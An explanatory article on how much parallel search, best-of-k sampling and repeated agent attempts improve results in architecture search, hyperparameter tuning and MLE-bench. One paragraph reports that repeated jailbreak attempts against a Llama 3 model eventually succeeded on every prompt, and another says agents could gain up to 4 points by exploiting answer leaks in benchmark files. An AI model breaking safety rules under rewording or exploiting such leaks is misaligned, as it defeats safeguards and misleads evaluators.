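# Returns to massively parallel search in architecture search, evolutionary algorithm discovery and repeated agent attempts

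## What parallel search is and what it is compared with

In machine learning research, parallel search means trying many candidates at once and keeping the one that scores best. A candidate may be a set of training options, a neural network architecture, a short program, or a complete solution written by an AI agent. The older approach is to run one experiment, interpret the result, and use it to choose the next one. Most projects combine the two, so researchers must decide how to divide a given budget between trying more candidates and running more rounds of learning from them.

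Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, in many small steps until its outputs on example data come close to the right ones. Researchers have to choose other settings, called hyperparameters, before training starts, such as the size of each adjustment (the learning rate) or the number of layers in the network. A bad setting can ruin the run. To compare settings, researchers measure each trained model on data held back from training, which gives a validation score.

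A language model produces text, including computer code. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program runs the commands it writes and returns the output, so that it can write the next command. That program, which supplies the tools, the memory and the loop, is called the scaffold (many authors write "harness"). The scaffold can matter a good deal. In the tests in *AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), the scaffold ZeroClaw raised the model Gemma's scores on all five question-answering benchmarks and lowered the model Qwen's scores on all five.

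### Sixty-four experiments, spent four ways

Suppose a team wants to tune a model and has enough computing time for 64 training runs, each taking one hour on one graphics processor (GPU). Each run is an attempt, meaning one complete try at a task that ends in a candidate someone can score. If an agent works on a larger task for a day and submits one solution, the whole day is one attempt, however many experiments the agent runs.

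The search space is the set of candidates the search can produce. Its designers fix it in advance, so increasing the budget cannot produce candidates outside it. White, Safari and colleagues (2022) report in *Neural Architecture Search*, a survey of automated network design, that common search spaces range from a few thousand candidates to more than 10²⁰.

The evaluator is the procedure that scores a candidate automatically. In the tuning example, it computes the validation score. *Frontier-Eng* (2026), a benchmark of 47 engineering tasks, uses evaluators that report whether a candidate meets every hard constraint and how good it is. For a battery-charging task, the evaluator is a simulator, and a charging plan that breaks the voltage or temperature limits counts as a failure but, like any failed candidate, still uses up budget.

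The team could spend its 64 runs in at least four ways.

- **Independent attempts.** The team draws 64 settings at random from the search space, trains all 64 models at once and keeps the best. This is random search.
- **Rounds with selection.** The team trains eight models, picks the best, makes eight altered versions of its settings, trains those, and so on for eight rounds. This is a simple evolutionary search.
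- **One agent, step by step.** An agent runs an experiment, reads the result, edits the training code and runs the next, 64 times.
- **A person who studies each result.** A researcher looks at how the training went as well as at the final score, forms a view of what is limiting the model, and designs the next experiment to test it.

In guided iteration, a person or an agent interprets each result and uses it to choose the next experiment. A researcher does this by definition. An agent does it to the extent that it learns more from a result than whether it was better or worse, while evolutionary selection uses only the score.

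Google's practitioner guide, *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, describes guided iteration as a loop in which people pick a goal for the next round, design experiments for it, learn from the results, and decide whether to adopt the change. It advises spending most of the time on understanding the problem and comparatively little on reducing validation error. Understanding helps partly because it lets people redraw the search space. For example, if the best learning rate in a round lies at the edge of the range tried, the guide advises widening the range and running again. A random search over a fixed range can't make that correction. A round of guided iteration usually includes many runs, so human experts seldom work strictly one experiment at a time.

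The table sets out the costs. It assumes that the agent needs one minute between runs and the researcher one hour.

| Way of spending 64 runs | GPUs in use | Elapsed time | GPU time | Other cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 64 | 1 hour | 64 GPU-hours | almost none |
| Eight rounds of eight | 8 | 8 hours | 64 GPU-hours | almost none |
| One agent, step by step | 1 | about 65 hours | 64 GPU-hours | model calls |
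| A person who studies each result | 1 | 128 hours, or 16 working days | 64 GPU-hours | 64 hours of salary |

The computing bill is the same in every row, while the elapsed time varies more than a hundredfold. *Impact of HPO on AutoML Forecasting Ensembles* (2023) makes the same point about an actual tuning service, where 15 training jobs cost the same in parallel or in sequence but take 15 times as long in sequence. According to Google's *Quasi-random search*, running independent trials in parallel or in sequence also gives statistically equivalent results, but this stops being true once a method uses earlier results to choose later trials.

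### Breadth, depth and serial depth

Breadth is the number of attempts or runs made in parallel. Depth is the number of successive rounds in which later candidates use the results of earlier ones. *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (Xing, He and colleagues, 2026) expresses the trade-off as C = T × N, where C is the budget of model calls, T is the number of rounds and N is the number of candidates in each round. With C = 64, the independent attempts have T = 1 and N = 64, the evolutionary search has T = 8 and N = 8, and the agent's chain has T = 64 and N = 1.

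Autoresearch, a system from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, is a well-known real example of the agent's chain. By default, it runs one experiment at a time on one GPU. In March 2026, Fortune (2026) described how Karpathy left its coding agent to improve the training of a small language model. Over two days, the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which together made a somewhat larger model train 11% faster.

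SkyPilot, which makes an open-source tool for running jobs on many machines, then gave an agent the same task with 16 GPUs. The agent submitted about 910 experiments in eight hours, in waves of 10 to 13. Each wave took roughly six minutes, so the search had a breadth of about a dozen and a depth of about 80. In one wave, the agent tried six network widths and found that a much wider network beat all its earlier adjustments. It then used about 140 experiments to retune the other settings for the wider network.

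Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of steps in a piece of research that must come one after another. It is a property of the research itself, whereas depth depends on how someone ran the search. Testing six widths on a single GPU takes six turns, but no test needs the outcome of another, so the six add only one step of serial depth. Retuning around the best width has to wait until that width is known. A single training run also contains a chain of steps, because each weight update starts from the weights the previous one produced. SkyPilot's wide network went through about 1,060 updates in its five minutes of training, and running other experiments in parallel doesn't shorten that chain.

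Running more experiments at once can sometimes remove the need to wait for earlier results, but it takes more runs in total. Suppose a search covers six widths and twelve combinations of other settings. Choosing the width first and the settings second takes 6 + 12 = 18 runs in two waves. Trying every width with every combination takes 6 × 12 = 72 runs in one wave. Each further choice of this kind adds to the number of runs if the choices are made one after another, but multiplies it if all combinations are tried at once.

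### Why evolutionary search has to wait

Evolutionary search produces new candidates over many rounds by altering earlier ones that scored well. In AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's version, a language model writes the alterations. A round may contain hundreds of candidates that can be tested in parallel, but the rounds must run in sequence because the search needs scores from earlier candidates to choose which ones to alter next. With 1,000 GPUs, the team in the example could train 1,000 models per round, but its eight rounds would still take eight hours.

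Uneven running times make the wait longer. If one model in each round of eight takes two hours to train instead of one, every round takes two hours and the search takes sixteen, with seven of the eight GPUs idle half the time. The same eight slow runs scattered among 64 independent attempts would delay the finish by one hour.

Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2018), in *A System for Massively Parallel Hyperparameter Tuning*, addressed this problem in a related method, successive halving. It trains many settings briefly, keeps the best fraction, trains those for longer, and repeats. With nine settings, for example, all nine get one unit of training, the best three get three units each, and the best one gets nine. Every run in a round must finish before any can advance, so one slow or crashed machine delays the rest. Their asynchronous version promotes a setting as soon as it ranks in the top fraction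 of those finished so far, and gives idle machines new settings to try. Li and colleagues say the number of mistaken promotions is roughly the square root of the number of settings in the first round, which would be about 100 in 10,000.

*Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) carries out the rounds of search during training. A group of models trains in parallel, and periodically a weak one copies the weights and hyperparameters of a stronger one, with small changes to the hyperparameters. The whole search therefore takes no longer than one training run. Asynchronous schemes like this avoid waiting for the slowest machine, but each child still depends on its parent, so adding GPUs does not shorten the chain from parent to child.

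### How the unit of budget changes the winner

A search's budget is the total amount it uses, measured in attempts, model calls, tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), GPU-days (one GPU running for one day), hours or dollars. The unit matters because two searches with equal budgets in one unit usually have unequal budgets in another, so which search is better can depend on the unit.

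Parallel search takes less elapsed time than serial search but gets less from each evaluation. The clearest example comes from outside machine learning research. *On the implementation of a global optimization method for mixed-variable problems* (2020) compared serial and parallel versions of one optimisation program and found that c processors gave a speedup of roughly √c. At that rate, sixteen processors finish in about a quarter of the time but use about four times as much processor time.

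SkyPilot's parallel search was also faster but used more computing. SkyPilot estimates that the agent reached its best result in about 8 hours with 16 GPUs, compared with 72 hours with one. That is 128 GPU-hours against 72, or nearly twice the computing. SkyPilot put its GPU bill at about $260, plus $9 for the agent's model calls. At its price of $2 per GPU-hour, 72 hours on one GPU would have cost about $144. SkyPilot simulated the one-GPU search instead of running it, so the comparison leaves out anything an agent might have gained by thinking after each result.

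Sequential search can also require more computation than parallel search. *CHART* (2026) trained two search agents from the same base model and allowed each about 25 searches per question. One made a single search per turn, and the other made about four. The parallel agent was 4.0 percentage points more accurate. The sequential agent processed 2.5 times as many input tokens because it had to reread its growing record at every turn.

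Counting attempts or model calls also favors large models, because each of their calls uses more arithmetic. Xing and colleagues found that larger models led at equal numbers of calls, but much of that lead disappeared when they counted arithmetic operations. *The Larger the Better?* (2024) addresses this by setting a limit in operations or seconds and letting each model make as many attempts as fit, which gives small models more tries. Token counts are not a reliable substitute for time either. Zhou and colleagues found that on competition mathematics, Qwen wrote 24.6% fewer tokens using the OpenCode scaffold than when it answered directly, but took 49.6% longer.

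The unit of comparison matters even more when people are involved. At $2 per GPU-hour, the 64 runs cost $128. If the researcher's time costs $100 an hour, 64 hours of study add $6,400, enough for 3,200 more runs. Matching by attempts compares the researcher's 64 experiments with 64 random ones, while matching by dollars compares them with more than 3,200. If each run cost $10,000 instead, the researcher's salary would be a small part of the total, and both methods would give nearly the same number of random runs.

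### Breadth against guided iteration

The returns to a search are the improvement in its best result per unit, or per doubling, of budget, and they tend to shrink. The first 200 or so experiments by SkyPilot's agent lowered a measure of prediction error by 0.022, while its last 200 brought gains of less than 0.0001. That search was both wide and deep, so its results don't show whether breadth or depth stopped producing gains. The question is whether the best result stops improving sooner when the budget goes to breadth than when it goes to guided iteration. The answer bears on how far extra computers alone could speed up research.

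In 2017 Jaderberg and colleagues assumed that sequential methods, including hand tuning, generally find the best solutions if there is time to run them. Recent tests with language models have given conflicting results. *Frontier-Eng* reports that depth remains crucial for hard-won improvements under a fixed budget. *From Search to Research* (2026), which had agents look for signals that predict financial returns, found that parallel search beat sequential search for all three models tested. However, its total budget was only ten iterations, which leaves a sequential search little time to pull ahead.

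Any such comparison has to hold the amount of search fixed. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) warns that an apparent gain from a better system can come simply from more search, because the same agents with the same tools score higher when they can keep the best of several runs. Google's guidance gives a rough benchmark for adaptive methods. It reports from experience that, when many trials run at once, an automated method that learns from earlier trials very rarely beats a non-adaptive search with twice the budget. The guidance calls this evidence anecdotal, and it concerns tuning algorithms, which cannot change their own search space as a researcher can.

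## How fast the best of k attempts should improve

If the attempts are independent and the evaluator scores each one correctly, probability theory gives the returns to making more of them. They depend on how the expected best-of-k, the highest score that k attempts will produce on average, grows with k.

Let F(x) be the chance that a single attempt scores x or less. The best of k attempts scores x or less only if all k do, which has probability F(x)ᵏ when the attempts are independent. Suppose one attempt in 100 beats a certain score, so that F(x) = 0.99. The chance that 100 attempts all fail to beat it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the best of 100 beats that score about 63% of the time. As a rule of thumb, the best of k attempts is close to the score that one attempt in k exceeds. For scores that cannot be negative, the expected best is the integral of 1 − F(x)ᵏ over x from zero to infinity.

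*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which five runs score 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9. The expected best of one run is the mean, 5.4. The five runs form ten pairs, and the higher score is 4 in one pair, 5 in two, 7 in three and 9 in four, so the expected best of two runs is 7.1. The same method gives 8.0 for three runs, 8.6 for four and 9 for all five. The gain from each extra run therefore shrinks from 1.7 to 0.9, 0.6 and then 0.4.

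Putting the five scores into F(x)² gives 6.76 for two runs instead of 7.1, because that formula includes pairs that use the same run twice. Averaging over pairs of different runs is the better estimate of what two fresh attempts would reach, since it is correct on average whatever distribution the five runs came from. This method is least reliable when k is close to the number of runs. Its estimate for five runs depends only on the run that scored 9, and no estimate can exceed the best score observed.

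### How the tail of the distribution sets the returns

How fast the best score grows with k depends on how quickly high scores become rare, that is, on the upper tail of the score distribution. This follows from the rule of thumb that the best of k attempts scores about x, where x is the score that a single attempt has a 1/k chance of exceeding.

For normally distributed scores (the bell curve), the chance of exceeding x falls roughly as e^(−x²/2), with x measured in standard deviations above the mean. Setting this chance to 1/k gives x ≈ √(2 ln k), so the expected best of k attempts is roughly the mean plus σ√(2 ln k), where σ is the standard deviation. This formula overshoots at practical values of k. Wang and colleagues calculate that the expected best of 100 attempts is 2.51σ above the mean, while the formula gives 3.03σ. By their exact figures, going from one attempt to two adds 0.56σ,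 from 10 to 20 adds 0.33σ, and from 100 to 200 adds 0.24σ. High scores quickly become rare, with about one attempt in 44 beating the mean by 2σ, one in 740 by 3σ, and one in 32,000 by 4σ.

With an exponential tail, the chance that an attempt scores above x falls as e^(−x), and the best score grows with ln k, so each doubling of the number of attempts adds the same amount. With a power-law tail, the chance falls as 1/x^α for some constant α, and the best score grows as k^(1/α). If α is 2, four times as many attempts double the best score. If scores are bounded, the best score can only close the gap to the ceiling. *Impact of Rankings and Personalized Recommendations in Marketplaces* (2025) works out the expected maximum for four kinds of tail, including these three, to study how much customers gain from choosing among many products.

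| Distribution of scores | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 | Growth for large k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean 0, σ = 1 | 0 | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 | roughly √(2 ln k) |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 1 | 2.93 | 5.19 | 7.49 | ln k + 0.58 |
| Power law, chance of exceeding x is 1/x² | 2 | 5.68 | 17.7 | 56.1 | 1.77√k |
| Bounded, uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.909 | 0.990 | 0.999 | gap to the ceiling about 1/k |

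The units differ from row to row, so values can be compared only within a row. Some tails fall more slowly than an exponential but faster than a power law. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) covers tails that fall as e^(−x^θ) and finds that the best score grows at most in proportion to (ln k)^(1/θ). Setting θ to 2 gives the normal case, and setting it to 1 gives the exponential. With θ = ½, the bound is proportional to (ln k)², so it more than doubles between 100 and 1,000 attempts.

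Which row real attempts follow has to be measured, and the evidence so far favors thin tails. In *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, Li, Qian and Mou (2026) sampled 5,000 answers at a time from a small language model working on a competition mathematics problem and scored them with a second model. The bulk of the scores was often lopsided, but the upper tail closely followed a normal curve.

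Wang and colleagues ran about 100 independent agents on each of 12 tasks, such as speeding up GPU code and completing formal proofs, with most runs lasting 12 hours. With 20 agents, the expected best made 60% to 94% of the improvement that about 100 agents brought. The four distributions in the table predict 92% for uniform scores, 74% for normal, 62% for exponential and 38% for the power law. All 12 tasks therefore seem to fall roughly between the exponential distribution and the uniform one, which has a hard ceiling. But 100 runs could miss a very rare, very good result, so the tail could still be heavy further out.

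A normal curve fitted to all the scores can still predict the best score badly. It was accurate on a task that asked agents to train a classifier, where the mean was 52.1 and σ was 11.8. Those figures predict 81.7 for the best of 100, and the measured figure was 81.5. On an advertisement-placement task with a maximum of 100 points, the same calculation predicts 107, but the best of 100 scored 77.3. A long lower tail of failed runs had inflated σ without making high scores any more likely. On one GPU task, the scores clustered just below a ceiling, and the prediction was 15.5 against a measured 11.8. Li, Qian and Mou avoid the error caused by low scores by fitting the normal curve only to the top scores.

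### Tasks that an attempt either passes or fails

A proof is valid or it isn't, and a repaired program passes its tests or fails them. For such tasks the usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, whether or not anyone could tell which one. If each attempt succeeds independently with chance p, all k fail with chance (1 − p)ᵏ, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p = 1%, pass@k is 9.6% for ten attempts, 63% for 100 and over 99.99% for 1,000. While success is still unlikely, doubling the attempts nearly doubles the chance of success. That is a far better return than in any row of the table above except the power law. Once success is likely, further attempts add little.

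The curve looks quite different on benchmarks, which average over many tasks. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known measurements, from up to 10,000 attempts per problem with models of that time. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs to fix, an open model solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. On a set of competitive programming problems, a small model, Gemma-2B, solved 0.02% with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. Pythia models solved none of those problems in 10,000 attempts.

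If every SWE-bench problem had had the same 15.9% chance of being solved on each attempt, ten attempts would have solved 82% of them and 250 would have solved practically all. The measured curves were much flatter. Brown and colleagues found that the logarithm of the share solved often followed a power law in k, but a set of formal proofs was the clearest exception.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference. The failure rate on each problem did fall exponentially, as the formula predicts, but averaging over problems of mixed difficulty produced a power law. After k attempts, the problems still unsolved are mostly those with p below about 1/k. If the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), the share of problems with p below 1/k is proportional to k⁻ᵇ, so the unsolved share shrinks at that rate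 too. For example, when p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, b is 1 and the average unsolved share is exactly 1/(k + 1). When b is 0.3, making ten times as many attempts only halves the unsolved share. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the link holds in both directions, so a power law in the average also implies that the density has this form near p = 0.

This explanation also accounts for an exception. In tests of jailbreaking, where an attacker rewords a request until a model breaks its safety rules, the success rate against one Llama 3 model rose faster than any power law. Every prompt in the set worked against that model within the budget, so no nearly impossible cases slowed the rise in the average success rate.

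Extrapolating such curves is risky. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, point out that the unsolved share may be the sum of two power laws, a large term that shrinks quickly and a small one that shrinks slowly. For example, if the share unsolved after k attempts is 0.9/k + 0.1/k^0.1, a power law fitted at one and ten attempts predicts that 0.5% of problems remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts, but the true figure is 5.1%. Kazdan and colleagues get better forecasts by estimating the spread of difficulty directly and spending more of the trial attempts on the hardest problems.

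### Straight lines on logarithmic charts

In an invented example with four tasks, a single attempt succeeds with chance 1/2, 1/20, 1/200 and 1/2,000 respectively. The average pass@k is 14% for one attempt, 36% for ten, 61% for 100 and 85% for 1,000. Researchers usually plot such results with a logarithmic horizontal axis, on which each equal step multiplies the number of attempts by the same factor. The four averages lie almost on a straight line on that chart because each tenfold increase in attempts adds 22 to 25 percentage points.

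On a linear axis, the same data form a curve that flattens almost immediately. The first nine extra attempts add 2.5 points each, the next 90 add 0.27 each, and the next 900 add 0.026 each. It is therefore correct to call the trend either straight or saturating, depending on whether returns are measured per tenfold increase in budget or per attempt.

The philosopher Toby Ord discussed charts of this kind in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), which questioned the excitement over OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3. Their scores rose in a straight line when computing per question was plotted on a logarithmic axis. Steady gains that require exponentially more computing are, in Ord's words, "the characteristic signature of brute force". The *Large Language Monkeys* curves, which came from brute-force repeated attempts, also looked fairly straight between about 20% and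 80%. A straight line on such a chart therefore can't show that a system is doing anything cleverer than repeated attempts. Ord guessed that o1 was doing something cleverer, but didn't base that guess on the chart.

The useful comparison is between whole curves of results against budget. A curve shifted to the left reaches the same results with a budget smaller by a constant factor. Ord would be more impressed by a higher plateau or a steeper slope, and cites the human curve in the evaluation group METR's comparison of people and models on machine learning research tasks. Slope and plateau would also distinguish guided iteration from best-of-k, provided both curves cover the same range of budgets.

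Logarithmic returns can still justify the spending. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. At the upper end of that range, a constant budget moves one tenfold step along the chart each year. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* raises the possibility of thresholds, where a $100,000 query solves an open research problem that a $100 query can't, so a small rise in score could carry most of the value. Ord replies to the general optimism in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), saying that inputs can't keep growing exponentially forever, although new methods may start new S-curves on top of the old ones.

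### Can best-of-k beat logarithmic returns?

A short proof shows that, for a wide class of distributions, best-of-k can do no better than logarithmic growth, even with a perfect evaluator. Let M(t) be the average of e^(t × score) over single attempts, for some positive number t. Then

e^(t × expected best) ≤ average of e^(t × best) ≤ k × M(t).

The first step holds because the exponential curve bends upwards, so the average of the exponentials is at least the exponential of the average. The second holds because the largest of k positive numbers is never more than their sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

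expected best ≤ (ln k + ln M(t)) / t.

For a fixed t, ln k is the only term in the bound that grows with the number of attempts. For normal scores, choosing the t that minimizes the bound for each k gives the mean plus σ√(2 ln k), so the familiar formula is an upper limit as well as an approximation.

The proof requires M(t) to be finite for some positive t, but with a power-law tail it is infinite. Heavy tails are therefore an exception, though a narrow one in machine learning, because accuracy, pass rates and anything else with a maximum cannot have them. Speedups have no fixed maximum. If they follow a power law, their logarithms follow an exponential distribution, so the same search has power-law returns when speedup is measured directly and logarithmic returns when it is measured in orders of magnitude. The evaluator must also recognize the rare excellent candidate. *Tail Competition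 Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano and Ishibashi, 2026) shows that extra attempts can do harm when wrong answers dominate the highest scores.

Another possible way around logarithmic returns is to make the number of candidates grow much faster. The economist Charles Jones showed in *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2023) that an economy can grow exponentially by drawing ideas from thin-tailed distributions if the number of draws grows combinatorially. With n ingredients there are 2ⁿ possible combinations, so each new ingredient doubles the number of candidates. If the distribution has an exponential tail, each doubling adds a constant amount to the best candidate. This could help when combinations take little compute to check, but a search that trains every candidate needs 2ⁿ training runs, and its best result still improves only logarithmically with the number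 of runs.

Refinement is the more practical exception, because the proof covers only choosing among attempts drawn from a fixed distribution. Suppose that scores average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and that an agent refining its work starts at 50 and gains half a point per step. After ten attempts or steps, best-of-k reaches 65 and refinement reaches 55. Refinement catches up between 40 and 50 steps, and after 100 it reaches 100, while best-of-k reaches 75.

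The returns to refinement then depend on how the gain per step changes. If the gain at step t shrinks in proportion to 1/t, the total grows only with ln t, so refinement has logarithmic returns as well. Refinement beats logarithmic returns in the long run only if the gains shrink more slowly than 1/t. If they shrink as 1/√t, for instance, the total grows as √t.

The available measurements do not support the assumption of constant gains. In SkyPilot's search, gains shrank faster than 1/t. At a 1/t rate, the last 200 experiments would have brought at least nine times the improvement they did. In the classifier task of Wang and colleagues, the average agent scored 52.0 after six hours and 52.7 after twelve. In both cases, agents worked within a fixed setup and may have been close to the highest achievable score, so the results are weaker evidence about a researcher who can change the setup.

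Even a little sequential depth can improve the distribution that the attempts come from. Li, Qian and Mou's method generates several partial answers, makes a few trial completions of each, and uses the upper tail of their scores to predict which partial answer would yield the highest score. It then spends the rest of the budget on that one. This takes only two rounds, and the attempts within each can run in parallel. Li, Qian and Mou prove that, if the tails are normal, ordinary best-of-k would need a polynomially larger budget to match this method. Such large savings are possible because √(2 ln k) grows so slowly. At 100 attempts, increasing the standard deviation by only 10% raises the expected best score about as much as making another 100 attempts.

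### When attempts are not independent

Repeated attempts improve the best score less when they share a source of variation. Suppose a model writes one plan, 100 agents carry it out, and half of the variance in normally distributed scores comes from the plan. Because only the execution varies between agents, their expected best is 1.77σ above the mean, compared with 2.51σ for 100 fully independent attempts. About 16 independent attempts would do as well. If the plan accounts for 90% of the variance, the expected best of the 100 agents is lower than that of three independent attempts.

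Shared mistakes also cap pass@k. If there is a 20% chance that the shared plan is based on a misreading of the task that makes every attempt fail, pass@k can't exceed 80%, however large k is.

Spreading attempts out on purpose has the opposite effect. If the score rises steadily from 0 to 1 along the range of a single hyperparameter, ten random values give an expected best of 0.91. Cutting the range into ten equal parts and trying one random value in each gives 0.95. At most points on the curve, this helps by a constant factor. The logarithmic limit still applies, because the proof above doesn't assume that attempts are independent. The expected value of a sum is the same whether or not its terms are related.

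Feedback changes the chance of success from one attempt to the next, so the formula has to multiply each attempt's chance of failure. Kazdan and colleagues state that their method assumes fresh attempts with a fixed chance of success, which excludes agents that reflect on their failures or repair code after seeing it run. If each failure raised an agent's chance of success by one percentage point, starting from 1%, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 43% of the time, compared with 9.6% if the chance stayed at 1%. Feedback can also narrow a search. Wang and colleagues found that agents who could read one another's results copied the leading solution, which helped small teams but made large ones converge.

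## Repeated attempts at machine learning engineering tasks

OpenAI's *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) is the usual test of how well AI agents build machine learning systems. It uses 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model for a given dataset. An agent receives the task description and training data, and has 24 hours on a machine with one GPU. It submits predictions for test examples whose answers it cannot see. A tool checks the file's format but gives no score, so the agent has to judge its work on training data it sets aside.

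A submission wins a medal if its score would have earned one on the original human leaderboard. Bronze requires a place in the top 40% in competitions with fewer than 250 teams, in the top 100 with 250 to 999 teams, and in the top 10% with 1,000 or more. The main score is the share of competitions in which the agent wins any medal. Chan and colleagues rated 22 of the competitions as low in complexity, 38 as medium and 15 as high. The 22 low-complexity competitions form MLE-bench Lite, a version of the test that is cheaper to run.

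### One attempt already contains a search

AIDE, a scaffold built for Kaggle competitions, performed best in the 2024 tests. It has the model write a complete script, runs it and records its validation score. It then asks the model to repair a failed script, improve a promising one or draft a new one. Each script becomes a node in a tree, with its revisions as branches. In these tests, AIDE stopped after 24 hours or 500 nodes and submitted the solution that looked best.

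One attempt with AIDE can therefore involve hundreds of candidates and many successive rounds. Comparing one attempt with eight means comparing one tree search with eight separate ones.

With OpenAI's GPT-4o, AIDE won medals in 8.7% of competitions, compared with 4.4% for OpenHands and 0.8% for MLAB, two general-purpose scaffolds. AIDE probably did better partly because it kept working for longer. OpenHands and MLAB tended to stop early, sometimes within minutes, although they were instructed to use the full day.

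### What more attempts and more hours bought in 2024

Chan and colleagues ran AIDE on every competition 16 times with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview and 36 times with GPT-4o, then calculated pass@k. The medal rate for o1-preview was 16.9% with one attempt and 34.1% with eight, an average gain of 5.7 percentage points per doubling of attempts. GPT-4o's rate rose from 8.7% with one attempt to 17.0% with six, or 3.2 points per doubling.

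These gains are far smaller than they would be if each model's attempts all had the same, independent chance of winning a medal in every competition. With a 16.9% chance per attempt, o1-preview would have won medals in 77% of competitions (1 − 0.831⁸) after eight attempts. The three doublings in the number of attempts would have added 14, 21 and 25 percentage points. GPT-4o would have reached 42% after six attempts.

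As with the benchmarks in the previous section, the explanation is that some tasks are much harder than others. The two o1-preview figures would fit a benchmark in which the agent had a 49% chance of winning on each attempt at 34% of the competitions and no chance at the rest. The real odds are probably more spread out, but in this simple model most of the extra attempts go to competitions that the agent has already won or cannot win.

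Each new medal therefore took more compute. One attempt at all 75 competitions takes up to 1,800 GPU-hours. The first attempt won about 13 medals, at roughly 140 GPU-hours each. The next seven attempts added medals in about 13 more competitions, at roughly 980 GPU-hours each.

Longer runs helped even less. Chan and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 hours instead of 24 and raised the limit to 5,000 nodes. The medal rate rose from 8.7% to 11.8%, or 1.5 points per doubling of time. The agent won many of its medals in the first couple of hours and added others slowly. The medal count sometimes fell because AIDE replaced a medal-winning solution with a worse one that it judged to be better.

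Four separate 24-hour attempts would have used about the same time as one 100-hour run. If each doubling of attempts added the same amount, GPT-4o would have reached about 15% with four attempts. However, pass@k counts a medal in any of the four attempts, while the agent had to choose one submission in the 100-hour run, so that choice may explain some of the difference.

A second GPU made no clear difference to GPT-4o's results. The model won medals in 10.2% of competitions, within the margin of error of its usual result. Chan and colleagues read several of the logs and found no attempt to use the second GPU.

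### The record in 2026

Medal rates are now several times higher. The table gives results on all 75 competitions, with the average where there were several runs.

| System | Model | Hours | GPUs | Runs | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE (2024) | GPT-4o | 24 | one A10 | 36 | 8.7% |
| AIDE (2024) | o1-preview | 24 | one A10 | 16 | 16.9% |
| ML-Master 2.0 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 24 | two 4090s | 3 | 56.4% |
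| MARS+ | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24 | two H100s | 3 | 62.7% |
| MLEvolve | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 12 | one H200 | 3 | 65.3% |
| ScienceFlow | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview | 24 | up to two | 3 | 70.2% |
| Pro² Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro | 24 | one A100 | 1 | 70.7% |
| Pro² Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro | 48 | one A100 | 1 | 76.0% |

The highest result comes from *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026). The system keeps a list of problems that may be limiting performance, possible solutions to each, and its confidence in them. It tests one change at a time and revises the list after each result, an automated form of guided iteration. Gemini 3.5 Flash writes and reviews the code, and the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro supervises. Another system, AIBuildAI-2, also reached 70.7% in 24 hours, using Claude Opus 4.7.

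*ScienceFlow* (Zhao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a Huawei system that saves its whole workspace after each result, so the agent can restore an earlier state and try something else when a line of work stalls. Its three runs won 54, 53 and 51 medals, so a difference of two or three medals between runs is normal. Pro² Agent won 53 medals in its 24-hour run and 57 in its 48-hour run, but with only one run of each length, chance could account for much of that gap.

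Faults in the benchmark also make small score differences hard to interpret. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) repaired four competitions before using them to compare published systems. In three, the files available to agents revealed test answers, and in the fourth, the files lacked data that the original competitors had. The benchmark's maintainers knew of the faults but left them to keep older results valid. An agent that exploited all three leaks could gain up to 4 points.

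ScienceFlow's results also show that repeated attempts can add little when an agent is already strong. Its three runs together won medals in 54 different competitions, as many as the best run won alone. An average run won medals in 70.2% of competitions, and at least one of the three runs did so in 72.0%, a gain of 1.1 percentage points per doubling of attempts. If every attempt had the same, independent chance of a medal in every competition, the three runs would have won medals in 97% of them. The gain was smaller because ScienceFlow won medals in nearly the same competitions each time.

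### Stronger models and better methods

More attempts can't plausibly explain the rise in scores since 2024. Even if o1-preview had kept gaining 5.7 points with each doubling of attempts, it would have needed about 670 attempts at each competition to reach the 70.7% that newer systems reach in one.

Better models explain much of the rise. In the 2024 tests, GPT-4o needed six attempts to match a single attempt by o1-preview with the same scaffold. Brilliantov and colleagues more recently compared coding agents on 29 of the competitions, with a limit of six hours per attempt. The preview version of DeepSeek V4 Pro won medals in 20.3% of attempts, and GLM 5.2 won them in 36.8%. Using a total of 24 hours for independent attempts by GLM 5.2, and submitting the one with the best validation score, raised its rate to about 47.5%. Changing the model therefore added 16.5 percentage points, and quadrupling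 the time added about 11 more.

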